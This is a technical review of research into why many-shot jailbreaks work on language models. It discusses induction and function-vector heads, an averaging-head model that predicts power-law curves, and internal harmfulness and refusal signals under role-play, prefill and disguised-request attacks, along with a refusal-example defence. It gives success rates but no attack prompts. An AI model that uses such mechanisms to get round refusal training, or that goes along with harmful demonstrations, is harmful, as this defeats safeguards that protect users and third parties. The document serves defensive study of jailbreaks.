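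Redundancy could also explain a small effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads from each of several models eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from induction. The loss was smallest in GPT-2 Large, apparently because other heads compensated. Removing up to 20% of all heads leaves fewer substitutes, but a small effect still doesn't prove that a head normally does nothing.

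Yin and Steinhardt found no clear relation between model size and function-vector score, so the widening gap does not mean that larger models have stronger function-vector heads. Llama 2 7B, one of their largest models, had unusually low scores. The trend also combines three model families and ends at 7 billion parameters, so extending it to current models requires further evidence, and extending it to attacks on them requires even more.

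### Why the earlier measure gave a different answer

Yin and Steinhardt found the reverse when they repeated the ablations with exclusion and measured the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced that difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

This is probably because ordinary text repeats names and phrases. Olsson and colleagues illustrated this with the opening of a Harry Potter novel. After induction heads had formed, the model was better at completing the name "Dursley" when it recurred, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. A text contains far more to copy by the 500th token than by the 50th, so copying alone improves the measure. In a task such as giving the capital of a country that isn't among the examples,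 the right answer doesn't appear in the prompt, so copying can't supply it.

The same distinction affects the evidence on many-shot jailbreaking. Anil and colleagues tracked the likelihood of harmful answers, which may share phrases and layout with the demonstrations. Induction heads could make those shared parts more likely even if the model were no more inclined to comply. Anil and colleagues' simplified model of induction heads might therefore explain part of the power law without explaining why the model stops refusing.

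### How function-vector heads develop

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight stages in the training of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and those scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that shifted from function-vector to induction.

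One proposed explanation is that induction helps models learn the function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it because it works better. This fits the order of events in training, but it doesn't explain why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The ablation results count against this, since removing function-vector heads without notable induction scores still hurt performance substantially.

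Accuracy on the tasks began to improve when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads appeared. Induction heads may therefore contribute to accuracy early in training, even if a fully trained model can perform the tasks without most of them. To test whether induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

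### Later tests, including larger models

The most direct replication so far is *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026), which repeated the ablation with exclusion on three newly trained models. One was a standard 3-billion-parameter transformer, another started shallow and grew by duplicating its own layers during training, and the third ran the text through one block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads damaged performance on 19 tasks more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more damage to the token-loss difference.

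Induction heads still contributed to the tasks. When Kapl and colleagues removed a larger share of them, performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, so their importance depends partly on how the model is built. Early in the text, after the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads hurt predictions more than removing induction heads did, but that effect then largely levelled off. The effect of removing induction heads kept growing over the 4,096-token text, and eventually became the larger of the two in the grown and looped models. Many-shot prompts are much longer than that, so induction heads could influence the wording of a reply more than experiments with ten demonstrations suggest.

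Results for a much larger model seem to conflict with these findings. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) reports that removing induction heads from Llama 3 70B reduced average accuracy from 81.09% to 0.92%, while removing random heads reduced it to 77.89%. In Llama 2 7B, which Yin and Steinhardt also tested, removing induction heads reduced accuracy from 75.13% to 0.70%, although removing random heads also reduced it to 48.15%. These results contradict Yin and Steinhardt only if the removed heads do not include important function-vector heads, which exclusion is meant to ensure. They are a reason not to assume that the trend from 70 million to 7 billion parameters continues to 70 billion.

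Other studies support the view that the two kinds of head do different jobs. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) confirms that function-vector heads are causally important for abstractive tasks, whose answers the model cannot copy from the prompt. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied copying in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they removed 32 token induction heads from Llama 2 7B and asked it to copy a sentence, the model paraphrased it instead, keeping most of the meaning. It could still translate words and give synonyms, but could no longer copy nonsense. The results for Pythia were less clear.

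Feucht and colleagues attribute the preserved meaning to another kind of head, concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names as units of meaning. To separate the roles of the heads, they moved head outputs between translation prompts. Moving the output of concept induction heads changed which word the model translated but not the language of the answer, while moving the output of function-vector heads changed the language but not the word. The function-vector heads therefore specified what to do with the content, as the task-representation account requires.

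### Demonstrations with false labels

The closest of these experiments to harmful demonstrations is in *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which gave models text-classification tasks with a wrong label on every demonstration. The errors were consistent, so all positive reviews might be labeled "negative", for example. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate after false labels than after correct ones. In tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the demonstrations used, so it was following their pattern and not just making random errors.

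To find where this influence entered, Halawi and colleagues converted the residual stream after each layer into a prediction, as if the model had stopped there. In the early layers, correct and false demonstrations led to similar accuracy. The two accuracies then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 for nearly all datasets. After that point, accuracy improved with correct demonstrations and fell with false ones. They call this fall "overthinking" and found it in all 11 models they tested, including three trained to follow instructions.

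They then removed parts of the later layers. The table shows average accuracy on the classification tasks. "Late heads" means removing only the attention heads after a chosen layer, and "late layers" means removing everything after that layer.

| Model | Demonstrations | Full model | Without late heads | Without late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | False labels | 41.97% | 46.09% | 44.63% |
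| GPT2-XL | Correct labels | 54.19% | 54.09% | 53.68% |
| GPT-J | False labels | 37.42% | 47.58% | 47.72% |
| GPT-J | Correct labels | 65.54% | 64.46% | 64.00% |
| GPT-NeoX | False labels | 45.19% | 44.44% | 46.06% |
| GPT-NeoX | Correct labels | 61.68% | 60.86% | 62.15% |

In GPT-J, removing the late heads recovered about 10 points after false labels and lost about 1 point after correct ones. Removing only the other components of the late layers recovered almost nothing, so the false labels acted mainly through attention. In GPT-NeoX, removing the late heads did not help.

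Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to what they call false induction heads. These heads attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the current input, and make those labels more likely. If the input is a vegetable and earlier vegetables were falsely labeled "sport", such a head attends to "sport". They scored each head by its attention to the labels of same-class examples, minus its average attention to the labels of each other class. With three classes, a head that puts 60% of its attention on the same-class labels and 20% on the labels of the other two classes combined scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5.

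Setting the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J to zero reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations by 38.9% on average across 14 real datasets. Accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by only about 1.3 points, and removing five random heads had little effect. The five heads were chosen using a separate toy task with plants, sports and animals, so they seem to serve a fairly general function. Most of the gap remained, either because other components contribute or because setting outputs to zero caused damage of its own.

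False induction heads match inputs by class, whereas the standard definition of an induction head requires a repeated token. Halawi and colleagues published before function vectors were discovered, so they could not check whether any of these heads also had high function-vector scores. The overlap in GPT-J may be small, because its function-vector heads are mostly in early-middle layers and the false induction heads are in late ones. If the overlap is small, copying heads can matter a great deal when the prompt already contains the unwanted answer.

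### What to expect from harmful demonstrations

These results suggest that the task-representation account should give function-vector heads the main role. Literal copying can't produce a detailed answer to a new harmful request, because that answer isn't in the prompt. The demonstrations share a way of treating requests, and function-vector heads are the best-supported candidates for carrying that kind of information. Induction heads would then mainly copy format and wording.

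Induction heads could still matter despite their lesser role. The harmful demonstrations contain many compliant openings, and an induction head that copies one might start a harmful reply without any representation of a general compliance task. This would resemble what happens when demonstrations have false labels, where late heads copy an unwanted answer that the earlier layers did not favour.

These studies used only harmless or mislabelled tasks, and none measured whether a model would answer a harmful request. The natural test is to repeat the ablation with exclusion on a chat model given a many-shot prompt. If the account is right, removing function-vector heads should restore many of the refusals, while removing induction heads should mostly change the wording of the harmful replies.

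Even if neither ablation restored refusals, there could still be a task representation, because the function-vector score doesn't identify every head that carries a task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads that carry the rule "add one" from demonstrations in which every sum is one too high, and none of them are function-vector heads.

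## A simplified model in which one attention head averages the demonstrations

In an appendix to their 2024 study, Anil and colleagues calculated that if a single attention head averaged the demonstrations, the attack's success rate would approach its limit as a power law as the number of demonstrations grows. They also derived a power law from a form of attention dilution, so a power law is poor evidence for either explanation of many-shot jailbreaking.

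### The three stages

The model reduces the function-vector and task-vector findings to three stages:

1. The early layers gather the information in each demonstration at its last token. In the demonstration "grass → green", this summary forms at "green".
2. In a middle layer, one attention head attends equally to the last token of every demonstration and writes the average of the summaries into the residual stream just before the answer.
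3. The remaining layers combine this average with the final question and produce the answer. The demonstrations affect the answer only through the head's output.

Real models are more complicated than this simplified one. Todd and colleagues needed ten heads for a function vector in GPT-J, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* found that clear demonstrations receive more attention than ambiguous ones. The third stage also assumes that the language model's state for the final question does not depend on the prompt's length. This excludes passive dilution of the request, so the simplified model cannot be used to test for it.

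### Why averaging gives a power law

Let vᵢ be what the head would write if it gave all its attention to demonstration i. With n demonstrations, its output is

hₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ

Suppose the attacker draws the demonstrations independently at random from a large pool, and let v be the average of vᵢ over that pool. By the central limit theorem, hₙ is approximately normally distributed around v. Its typical distance from v shrinks as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of demonstrations halves that distance.

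The later layers turn this output into a probability of success, f(x + hₙ), where x stands for the final question. The argument is easiest to follow when the head's output is a single number. Write ε for the error hₙ − v, which averages zero and has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single summary. A Taylor expansion around v gives

f(x + v + ε) ≈ f(x + v) + f′·ε + ½·f″·ε²

where f′ and f″ are the slope and curvature of f at x + v. Averaging over many random prompts removes the middle term, because ε is as likely to help as to hurt. The average of ε² is σ²/n, so

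average success ≈ f(x + v) + f″·σ²/(2n)

The success rate therefore differs from its limit by an amount proportional to 1/n, a power law with exponent 1. When the output is a vector, this difference becomes Tr(HV)/(2n), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, V is the covariance matrix of the summaries, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Anil and colleagues print this term without the factor of ½, which should be there. For example, if f(h) = h², the average of f(hₙ) is exactly v² + σ²/n. The second derivative of f is 2, so the formula with the ½ gives the correct σ²/n, while the printed formula gives 2σ²/n. The missing factor doesn't change the exponent.

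In an earlier version of the paper, from April 2024, Anil and colleagues did not average over prompts, so the term f′·ε remained and the distance from the limit shrank only as 1/√n for varied demonstrations. That rate describes a typical single prompt. Their published curves average over many prompts, so the 1/n result applies to them.

### What the extra demonstrations do

In this derivation, the average of hₙ is v whether the prompt contains one demonstration or 200. More demonstrations make the head's output less noisy but not larger, whereas the task-representation account requires a representation that gets stronger.

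The success rate does not have to rise either. It approaches its limit from below if f curves downward at x + v and from above if f curves upward there. The following example uses invented numbers. The log-odds of compliance, defined as the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of complying to the probability of refusing, equal x + hₙ. Single summaries have a standard deviation of 2. The limiting log-odds are 2 in one case and −2 in the other, which correspond to success rates of 88% and 12%.

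| Demonstrations | Success rate (limit 88%) | Negative log-likelihood | Success rate (limit 12%) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.1% | 0.179 | 15.9% | 2.179 |
| 16 | 87.1% | 0.140 | 12.9% | 2.140 |
| 64 | 87.8% | 0.130 | 12.2% | 2.130 |

In the second case, adding demonstrations makes the attack less successful, because a short prompt is more likely than a long one to contain demonstrations that happen to be unusually persuasive on average. The average negative log-likelihood still falls in both cases, because the negative logarithm of this probability is convex. Anil and colleagues use this quantity for their power laws, so in principle the quantity they track could fall even as the attack succeeded less often.

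Claude 2.0's success rate did rise, by much more than a reduction in noise could readily explain. If the output is again a single number spread symmetrically around v, half of all single demonstrations would push towards compliance at least as hard as the average of many. With a limiting success rate of 73%, roughly the deception rate at 205 demonstrations, one demonstration would then succeed at least 36% of the time, but the observed rate was 0.39%. The model can still produce such a rise if the output has many dimensions, because the peculiarities of a single demonstration could block compliance until averaging cancelled them. But nearly every demonstration would have to fail alone while their average succeeded.

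### The start-of-sequence token

The second source of a power law is a token that the three-stage model first leaves out. Prompts begin with a special token that marks the start of the text. The softmax gives every token some weight, so the averaging head must spend part of its attention there. Let a₀ be the head's score for the start token, a₁ its score for each demonstration, and c = exp(a₀ − a₁). The start token then weighs as much as c demonstrations, and its share of the attention is

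share = c/(n + c)

If the start token weighs as much as 20 demonstrations, it receives 80% of the head's attention with 5 demonstrations, 50% with 20 and 7% with 256. For this, its attention score has to exceed a demonstration's by only ln 20, or about 3.

No earlier token can influence the start token, so what the head reads from it, v₀, is the same in every prompt. Setting the noise aside, the head's output is

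hₙ = v + (v₀ − v)·c/(n + c)

When n is much larger than c, the distance from v is close to (v₀ − v)·c/n. To first order in a Taylor expansion, the success rate again approaches its limit as 1/n. The start token alone produces this power law even when all the demonstrations are identical and there is no noise to average out. Anil and colleagues give the example of an induction head extending a sequence of one repeated token.

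Here, adding demonstrations does strengthen the task representation, raising their contribution to the output from 20% of full strength at n = 5 to 93% at n = 256. This model also fits Jiang and colleagues' 1/n measurements of task vectors better than averaging alone. Averaging explains why the variance between prompts shrinks, but it implies that the average vector is at its limit from the first demonstration. A shrinking contribution from some fixed token would explain why the average vector changes as demonstrations are added.

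### One curve, two explanations

The softmax reduces the start token's share of attention in the same way that it reduces the share of the safety-relevant tokens in passive dilution. If every demonstration has the same length, the safety-relevant tokens' share also has the form c/(n + c), with a different c.

The deception results for Claude 2.0 show how little the curve reveals about which of these is happening. Take c = 20, and suppose that the log-odds of compliance depend on the number of demonstrations as follows:

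log-odds = 8.35·n/(n + 20) − 6.63

The constants 8.35 and 6.63 make the formula match the observed rates at 32 and 205 demonstrations. It then gives these rates:

| Demonstrations | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.39% |
| 8 | 1.4% | 1.17% |
| 32 | 18.4% | 18.36% |
| 128 | 64.4% | 51.17% |
| 205 | 72.7% | 72.66% |

Apart from the overestimate at 128, the match is close, which is not surprising for a formula with three adjustable numbers and five data points. In task-representation terms, the demonstrations push towards compliance with a strength that grows towards 8.35, and they overcome a constant refusal signal of 6.63. But n/(n + 20) equals 1 − 20/(n + 20), so the same formula can also be written

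log-odds = 1.72 − 8.35·20/(n + 20)

In the passive dilution version, the model's tendency to comply stays fixed at 1.72, while a refusal signal starts near 8.35 and fades as its tokens lose their share of the attention. The two versions give the same success rate for every n, so even a precise measurement of success against the number of demonstrations can't tell them apart. Telling them apart requires changing the content of the prompt, or measuring inside the model whether the compliance signal grows or the refusal signal shrinks.

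The formula helps to explain why Claude 2.0's rate of harmful responses kept rising after 32 demonstrations, when task vectors for simple tasks have nearly settled. In the task-representation version, the demonstrations' share of the head's attention rises only from 62% to 91% between 32 and 205 demonstrations, but this quadruples the success rate because compliance and refusal are close to balance. Another possible explanation is that the head gives the task low attention scores, which would make c larger, so the task vector would need more demonstrations to form. Both explanations are compatible with a 1/n approach to the limit.

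### The predicted exponent and the observed slopes

Both sources predict an exponent of 1. The model's size can change the limit, the curvature, the amount of noise and the weight of the start token, but not the exponent. If the floor K in the power law were zero, then with an exponent of 1, multiplying the number of demonstrations by 64 would divide the negative log-likelihood by 64.

The observed slopes for harmful requests are much shallower. In Anil and colleagues' plot of the four harmful categories, the vertical axis covers roughly 400 to 560 and the horizontal axis covers 1 to 64 demonstrations. Judging from these ranges rather than a fit to the data, a straight line within the plot can fall with a slope of at most about 0.08 on logarithmic axes.

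Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reproduced the power law in Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 demonstrations. For attacks on the same model behind a filter that removes the standard speaker labels, they fitted slopes of 0.003 to 0.022. The fitted intercepts and final values imply that these slopes are per doubling of the number of demonstrations, so the corresponding exponents are below 0.1.

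A shallow slope does not rule out an exponent of 1, because the floor may be high. Even a fully compliant model gives a low probability to any particular wording of a long answer, so much of the negative log-likelihood is unrelated to refusal. For example, the curve 400 + 160/n has an exponent of 1 but falls only from 560 to 402.5 between 1 and 64 demonstrations. On logarithmic axes it would bend, with about three quarters of the fall occurring by the fourth demonstration. A line that stayed straight over the whole range would be evidence for a small exponent and against the averaging model.

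Yes/no questions are a better test, since their answers leave little room for different wording and the floor can be close to zero. For the questions about malevolent personality traits, the axes allow slopes as steep as 2.2, so an exponent of 1 is possible. But the measured slope could still depend on which part of the curve is measured. The start token's share c/(n + c) has a local slope of n/(n + c) on logarithmic axes. With c = 20, that is 0.2 at 5 demonstrations, 0.5 at 20 and 0.93 at 256. Two models with different values of c could therefore appear to have different exponents over the same range, even though both are approaching 1. This may explain the larger exponents that Anil and colleagues report in larger models, which the averaging model does not otherwise predict.

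### Attempts to test the model

Anil and colleagues left testing these mechanisms to future work. The closest later attempt is a curve-fitting argument by Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They point out that a simple power law levels off only at large n, while in-context learning curves for real models also tend to be flat at small n. They conclude that the simplified model "must not capture the real mechanism".

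That conclusion is too strong because the objection applies only to the simple power law. Anil and colleagues also fitted a bounded power law, C·(1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + K, which levels off at both ends. When α is 1 and n₀ equals c, its first term is C·c/(n + c), which has the same form as the start token's share. The start-token derivation therefore predicts the flat beginning that Arora and colleagues say the model lacks, and its result approximates a simple power law only when n is large.

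The evidence that bounded curves fit better is also thin. Arora and colleagues compared four formulas on small models trained on synthetic data, and on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tasks for the Gemma and Llama models included reasoning, personality questions and many-shot jailbreaking. The table gives the average error as a fraction of the average probability being predicted.

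| Formula | Synthetic, fitted to all data | Synthetic, predicted from first 5% | Real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

Most of the differences on real models were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula predicted the rest of the synthetic curves best when given only a small part of them, but Arora and colleagues do not claim this shows that language models are Bayesian, because other formulas fit equally well.

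In the Bayesian formula, evidence adds up instead of being averaged. The model starts with a prior probability for each task, and every demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the task it fits. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) applies this idea to jailbreaks. Safety training sets a prior in favour of safe behaviour, and each harmful demonstration adds evidence against it, except where it overlaps with the others. Without overlap, 200 demonstrations shift the log-odds 200 times as far as one does. The probability of refusing a single request eventually falls exponentially, which is faster than any power law.

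Even this difference can disappear in an average over many requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a similar effect when a model repeatedly attempts the same problems. On each problem, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the negative logarithm of the average success rate across problems falls as a power law. The power law comes from a tail of problems on which a single attempt almost never succeeds. Llama 3 8B had no such tail on harmful requests, and its average did not follow a power law.

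The same arithmetic applies to demonstrations. Suppose each demonstration adds b to the log-odds of compliance, and b is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across requests. As the number of demonstrations n grows, each request's refusal probability eventually falls roughly as e^(−bn), but the average over all requests falls as 1/n. Adding evidence can therefore give the same exponent as averaging noise or displacing the start token. Plotting each request separately would help distinguish adding evidence from averaging noise, because the two match only in the average over requests.

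Measuring attention tests the mechanism more directly than fitting curves does. *Attention Slipping* (2025) tracks how much attention four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters give to the harmful request during three kinds of jailbreak, including many-shot jailbreaking. The more of the jailbreak text the researchers replaced with a meaningless placeholder, the less attention the request lost. If each placeholder replaced one token, the prompts were equally long, so the content of the text was drawing attention away from the request. Strictly passive dilution does not predict that. The loss of attention is still a form of dilution, however, and it does not show whether any head averages the demonstrations.

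## What harmful demonstrations do to the internal signals behind refusal

Researchers have measured the internal signals behind refusal for many kinds of jailbreak but rarely for many-shot prompts. Much of the evidence below therefore comes from other attacks.

### Three ways for refusal to fail

Refusal takes at least two steps. The model registers that a request is harmful, and this produces a refusal signal strong enough to override its tendency to answer. These steps correspond to the harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues separated in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). Adding either direction while Llama 3 read harmless instructions made it refuse, up to 94% of the time with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. They then had the model reply with an accepting word if a request was harmful and a refusing word if it was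 harmless. The two directions had opposite effects on this task, which suggests that the harmfulness direction represents a judgement about the request and the refusal direction represents the act of refusing.

Refusal can therefore fail in three ways. A stronger push to comply may outweigh an intact refusal signal. The refusal signal may weaken even though the model still recognizes the request as harmful. The model may also stop recognizing the request as harmful, so that little refusal signal forms. The table illustrates these failures with invented numbers, assuming that the log-odds of compliance equal the push to comply minus the refusal signal.

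| | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal | Push to comply | Log-odds | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 6 | 6 | 2 | −4 | 2% |
| Refusal outweighed | 6 | 6 | 7 | +1 | 73% |
| Refusal weakened | 6 | 1 | 2 | +1 | 73% |
| Harm not registered | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 | 73% |

All three failures lead to the same behaviour, but only outweighed refusal matches the task-representation account as usually stated. Passive dilution predicts weakened refusal, or unregistered harm if the heads that detect harmfulness also attend less to the request. In a looser version of the task-representation account, the task representation could suppress the heads that produce refusal, so a weak refusal signal would fit both explanations.

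### The drift experiment

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how the internal states of two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, changed as the number of harmful demonstrations grew. They put between 1 and 16 demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and recorded each model's state at the last token of the prompt.

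To interpret these states on a scale from harmful to harmless, they applied principal component analysis to the states from a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts without demonstrations. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They then plotted the many-shot states on the two main directions.

In both models, the states with one demonstration lay among those of the harmful prompts. With two, four and eight demonstrations they moved step by step towards those of the harmless prompts, and with 16 they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. Chen and colleagues describe the movement as nearly linear and think each demonstration adds a small, consistent shift.

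Demonstrations can add different amounts even if the states lie in order along a straight path. The number of demonstrations doubled at each step, so if each one added the same amount, the state would move eight times as far between 8 and 16 demonstrations as between one and two. In the start-token model described earlier, where the start token weighs as much as 20 demonstrations, it would move less than four times as far. If every doubling moved the state equally far, each further demonstration would add less than the one before. Measuring these distances would help to choose between the models.

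The drift also leaves open which failure occurred. The models tend to refuse the harmful prompts that define the scale and answer the harmless ones, so movement towards the harmless side could mean that the request looks less harmful to the model, that the refusal signal has weakened, or that the model is preparing to answer a request it still registers as harmful. The test with reversed replies could separate these possibilities, but Chen and colleagues did not use it.

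They also claim that reaching the harmless side lets the request get past the refusal mechanism. Their own attack results make this doubtful. Qwen's state was entirely on the harmless side with 16 demonstrations, yet attacks on Qwen succeeded only 22.0% of the time with 32 and 39.5% with 256. The drift plot follows a fixed request while the success rates cover a whole benchmark, so the two need not match exactly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model can still refuse when its state looks harmless on these two directions.

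The largest weakness is that Chen and colleagues report no control with harmless demonstrations of the same length. Their harmful demonstrations also shared an opening phrase and a layout. The drift could come from the harmful content, the repeated format, or the difference between a long dialogue and the short, isolated prompts that define the scale. Kim and colleagues found that harmless demonstrations weakened refusal about as much as harmful ones in models from the same two families, so such a control could well have shown a similar drift.

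A similar shift occurs in attacks without openly harmful demonstrations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined conversations that escalate gradually towards a harmful goal, with no explicitly harmful context in any single turn. When the model was given only the last turn, its representations formed a distinct cluster. They moved towards the harmless cluster when it was given more of the conversation. Drift towards the harmless side is therefore not specific to many-shot jailbreaking. It could still reflect a learned tendency to comply, since the assistant cooperates throughout these conversations.

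### Does the prompt act like fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues explain the drift as implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. They argue that reading N harmful demonstrations has the same effect as briefly training the model on those N examples, although the stored weights stay the same. Their argument has two parts, and neither establishes the conclusion.

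One part builds on an algebraic identity. Let A(x) be the output of the attention heads for the request x alone, A(C, x) their output when the demonstrations C come first, and W the matrix that the model applies next. The effect of the demonstrations is then equivalent to a change in W:

W·A(C, x) = (W + ΔW)·A(x), with ΔW = W·(A(C, x) − A(x))·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Suppose the attention output is (1, 0) without the demonstrations and (1, 2) with them, and that W doubles every number. With the demonstrations, the result is (2, 4). A changed matrix that also adds four times the first input to the second output produces (2, 4) from (1, 0), without the demonstrations.

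The identity is correct, but it holds for any context, including a recipe or a string of random words. So it isn't evidence that harmful demonstrations change the effective weights the way training on harmful examples would. The change ΔW also depends on A(x), so it has to be computed separately for each request, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all requests.

The other part concerns the size of the shift. Let gᵢ be the change in the request's activation that a small training step on demonstration i would cause, and let η be the step size. Chen and colleagues derive

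shift ≈ (η/N)·Σᵢ gᵢ

This formula is an average, so the expected shift is as large with one demonstration as with 16, and the formula doesn't predict the growing drift it is supposed to explain. The simplified model in which one head averages the demonstrations has the same limitation.

Chen and colleagues write ordinary fine-tuning as a sum, without dividing by N. With a sum, 16 similar demonstrations would shift the activation 16 times as far as one, and the shift would never level off. But the derivation is valid only for small shifts. The curve would be more plausible if the step size η rose with N and then leveled off, though nothing in the fine-tuning argument explains why it should. The start-token model produces that curve from the softmax alone.

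The derivation also assumes the equivalence from the start, because it defines the state under many-shot prompting as the state after a training step. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation leaves out some details of the architecture and each model's safety training. Fine-tuning a copy of each model on the same demonstrations would test the equivalence directly, by comparing the resulting shift with the shift from the prompt. A second copy trained on harmless examples would show how much of the match depends on harmful content. Chen and colleagues report no such comparison, so implicit fine-tuning remains an analogy.

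### Why a refusal after the request works

In the proposed defence, Chen and colleagues insert one fixed example of the assistant refusing a harmful request between the real request and the model's reply. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this reduced the success of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 4.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.5% to 3.5% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Success fell from about 10% to between 4% and 5% in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is unclear how many demonstrations were used to measure the undefended rates for Llama and Qwen, because the results table gives 32 for both while the text gives 64 for Llama and 256 for Qwen. The defence had little effect on general ability. Chen and colleagues leave attacks adapted to the defence for future work.

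They explain the result as a correction to the request's activation, with the safety example pulling it back towards the harmful region. That can't happen in a model that processes text from left to right, because the state at each position depends only on the token there and those before it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point about another attack in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*. The safety example comes after the request, so it can't change the drifted state at the end of the request. It must have its effect at later positions, among its own tokens or where the reply begins.

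The effect of placement supports this. Llama's attack success rate was 58.0% with the safety example at the start of the prompt and 42.5% with it in the middle of the demonstrations. In both positions, the example came before the request and could have changed the request's activation, yet it worked far less well than at the end, where it could not. Order also shouldn't matter much if the prompt simply added up small training updates.

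The model may be imitating the most recent reply. It can't be doing this regardless of the request, because the safety example hardly increased refusals of harmless requests. In Llama, for example, the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous, rose from 9.0% to 9.2%. However, those requests did not follow harmful demonstrations. Alternatively, the harmfulness of the request may remain readable after the drift, and the safety example may push the model back towards refusal.

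A simple experiment could help separate the two explanations without access to the model's internals. Researchers would put a harmless request after the harmful demonstrations and then add the safety example. If the model answered the harmless request but refused harmful ones in the same place, it would still be distinguishing between them, so a failure to register harm could not be the main reason the attack succeeds. If it refused both, imitation would be the better explanation.

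### Which signals survive other jailbreaks

The same model can fail in different ways under different attacks. *HARC* (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in the two models from the drift experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, under other jailbreaks. An attack that asks the model to play an unrestricted character reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. An attack that disguises the request as a programming task reduced both signals, so the model's state resembled its state on a harmless prompt.

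A third attack uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The rewritten requests registered as harmless, yet the refusal signal became active and the model complied anyway, a combination that none of the three failures predicts. With both this attack and the role-playing one, the harmfulness and refusal signals returned strongly after the model had begun its harmful reply, too late to change its course. Studies of many-shot prompts should therefore measure both directions and specify where in the text they take each measurement.

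*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) tested 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models that are now outdated. In most of the models, successful attacks lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction. But the types that lowered it most were not the most successful, and one role-playing attack succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B though it lowered the signal less. The models may also have complied for a reason other than failing to detect harm.

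Prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, provide the clearest cases of a model representing a request as harmful without refusing it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) includes an exploratory test with 24 requests whose purpose could be innocent or harmful. Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 15 of them, and its activations for those 15 fell on the side of harmful intent. With a prefilled opening, it refused none. This is limited evidence, from one small model and 15 requests, but in any left-to-right model the opening can't alter how the model represents the request, because the request comes first.

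Hu and colleagues looked for where in a prompt refusal forms. They used 40 pairs of prompts that differed in a key word, one harmful and one harmless. They copied internal states from the harmful prompt into the harmless one and recorded when the model refused. Apart from the harmful word itself, the tokens just after it had the strongest effect, in the middle layers. The effect faded over later tokens and only partly returned at the last one. This pattern often survived attacks that suppressed the refusal signal at the end of the prompt.

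The drift experiment measured only the last token, so it could have missed a signal like this one nearer the request. It is uncertain whether such a signal survives many-shot prompting. Hu and colleagues expect it to persist in attacks that add text after the request. In a many-shot prompt, the demonstrations come first, and the model can draw on them at every token of the request. Many-shot jailbreaking could therefore suppress the refusal signal where it first forms, at the request's tokens, which an added suffix can't do.

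### Heads that refuse and heads that continue

During an attack, some attention heads stop contributing to refusal, while others continue to. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) found both kinds in Llama 2 7B (2023) and Llama 3 8B (2024). Their attacks included many-shot jailbreaking, but the main results pool it with several others. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they kept only those where the model refused the plain request but complied with the attack. This left 378 pairs of plain requests and attack prompts for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

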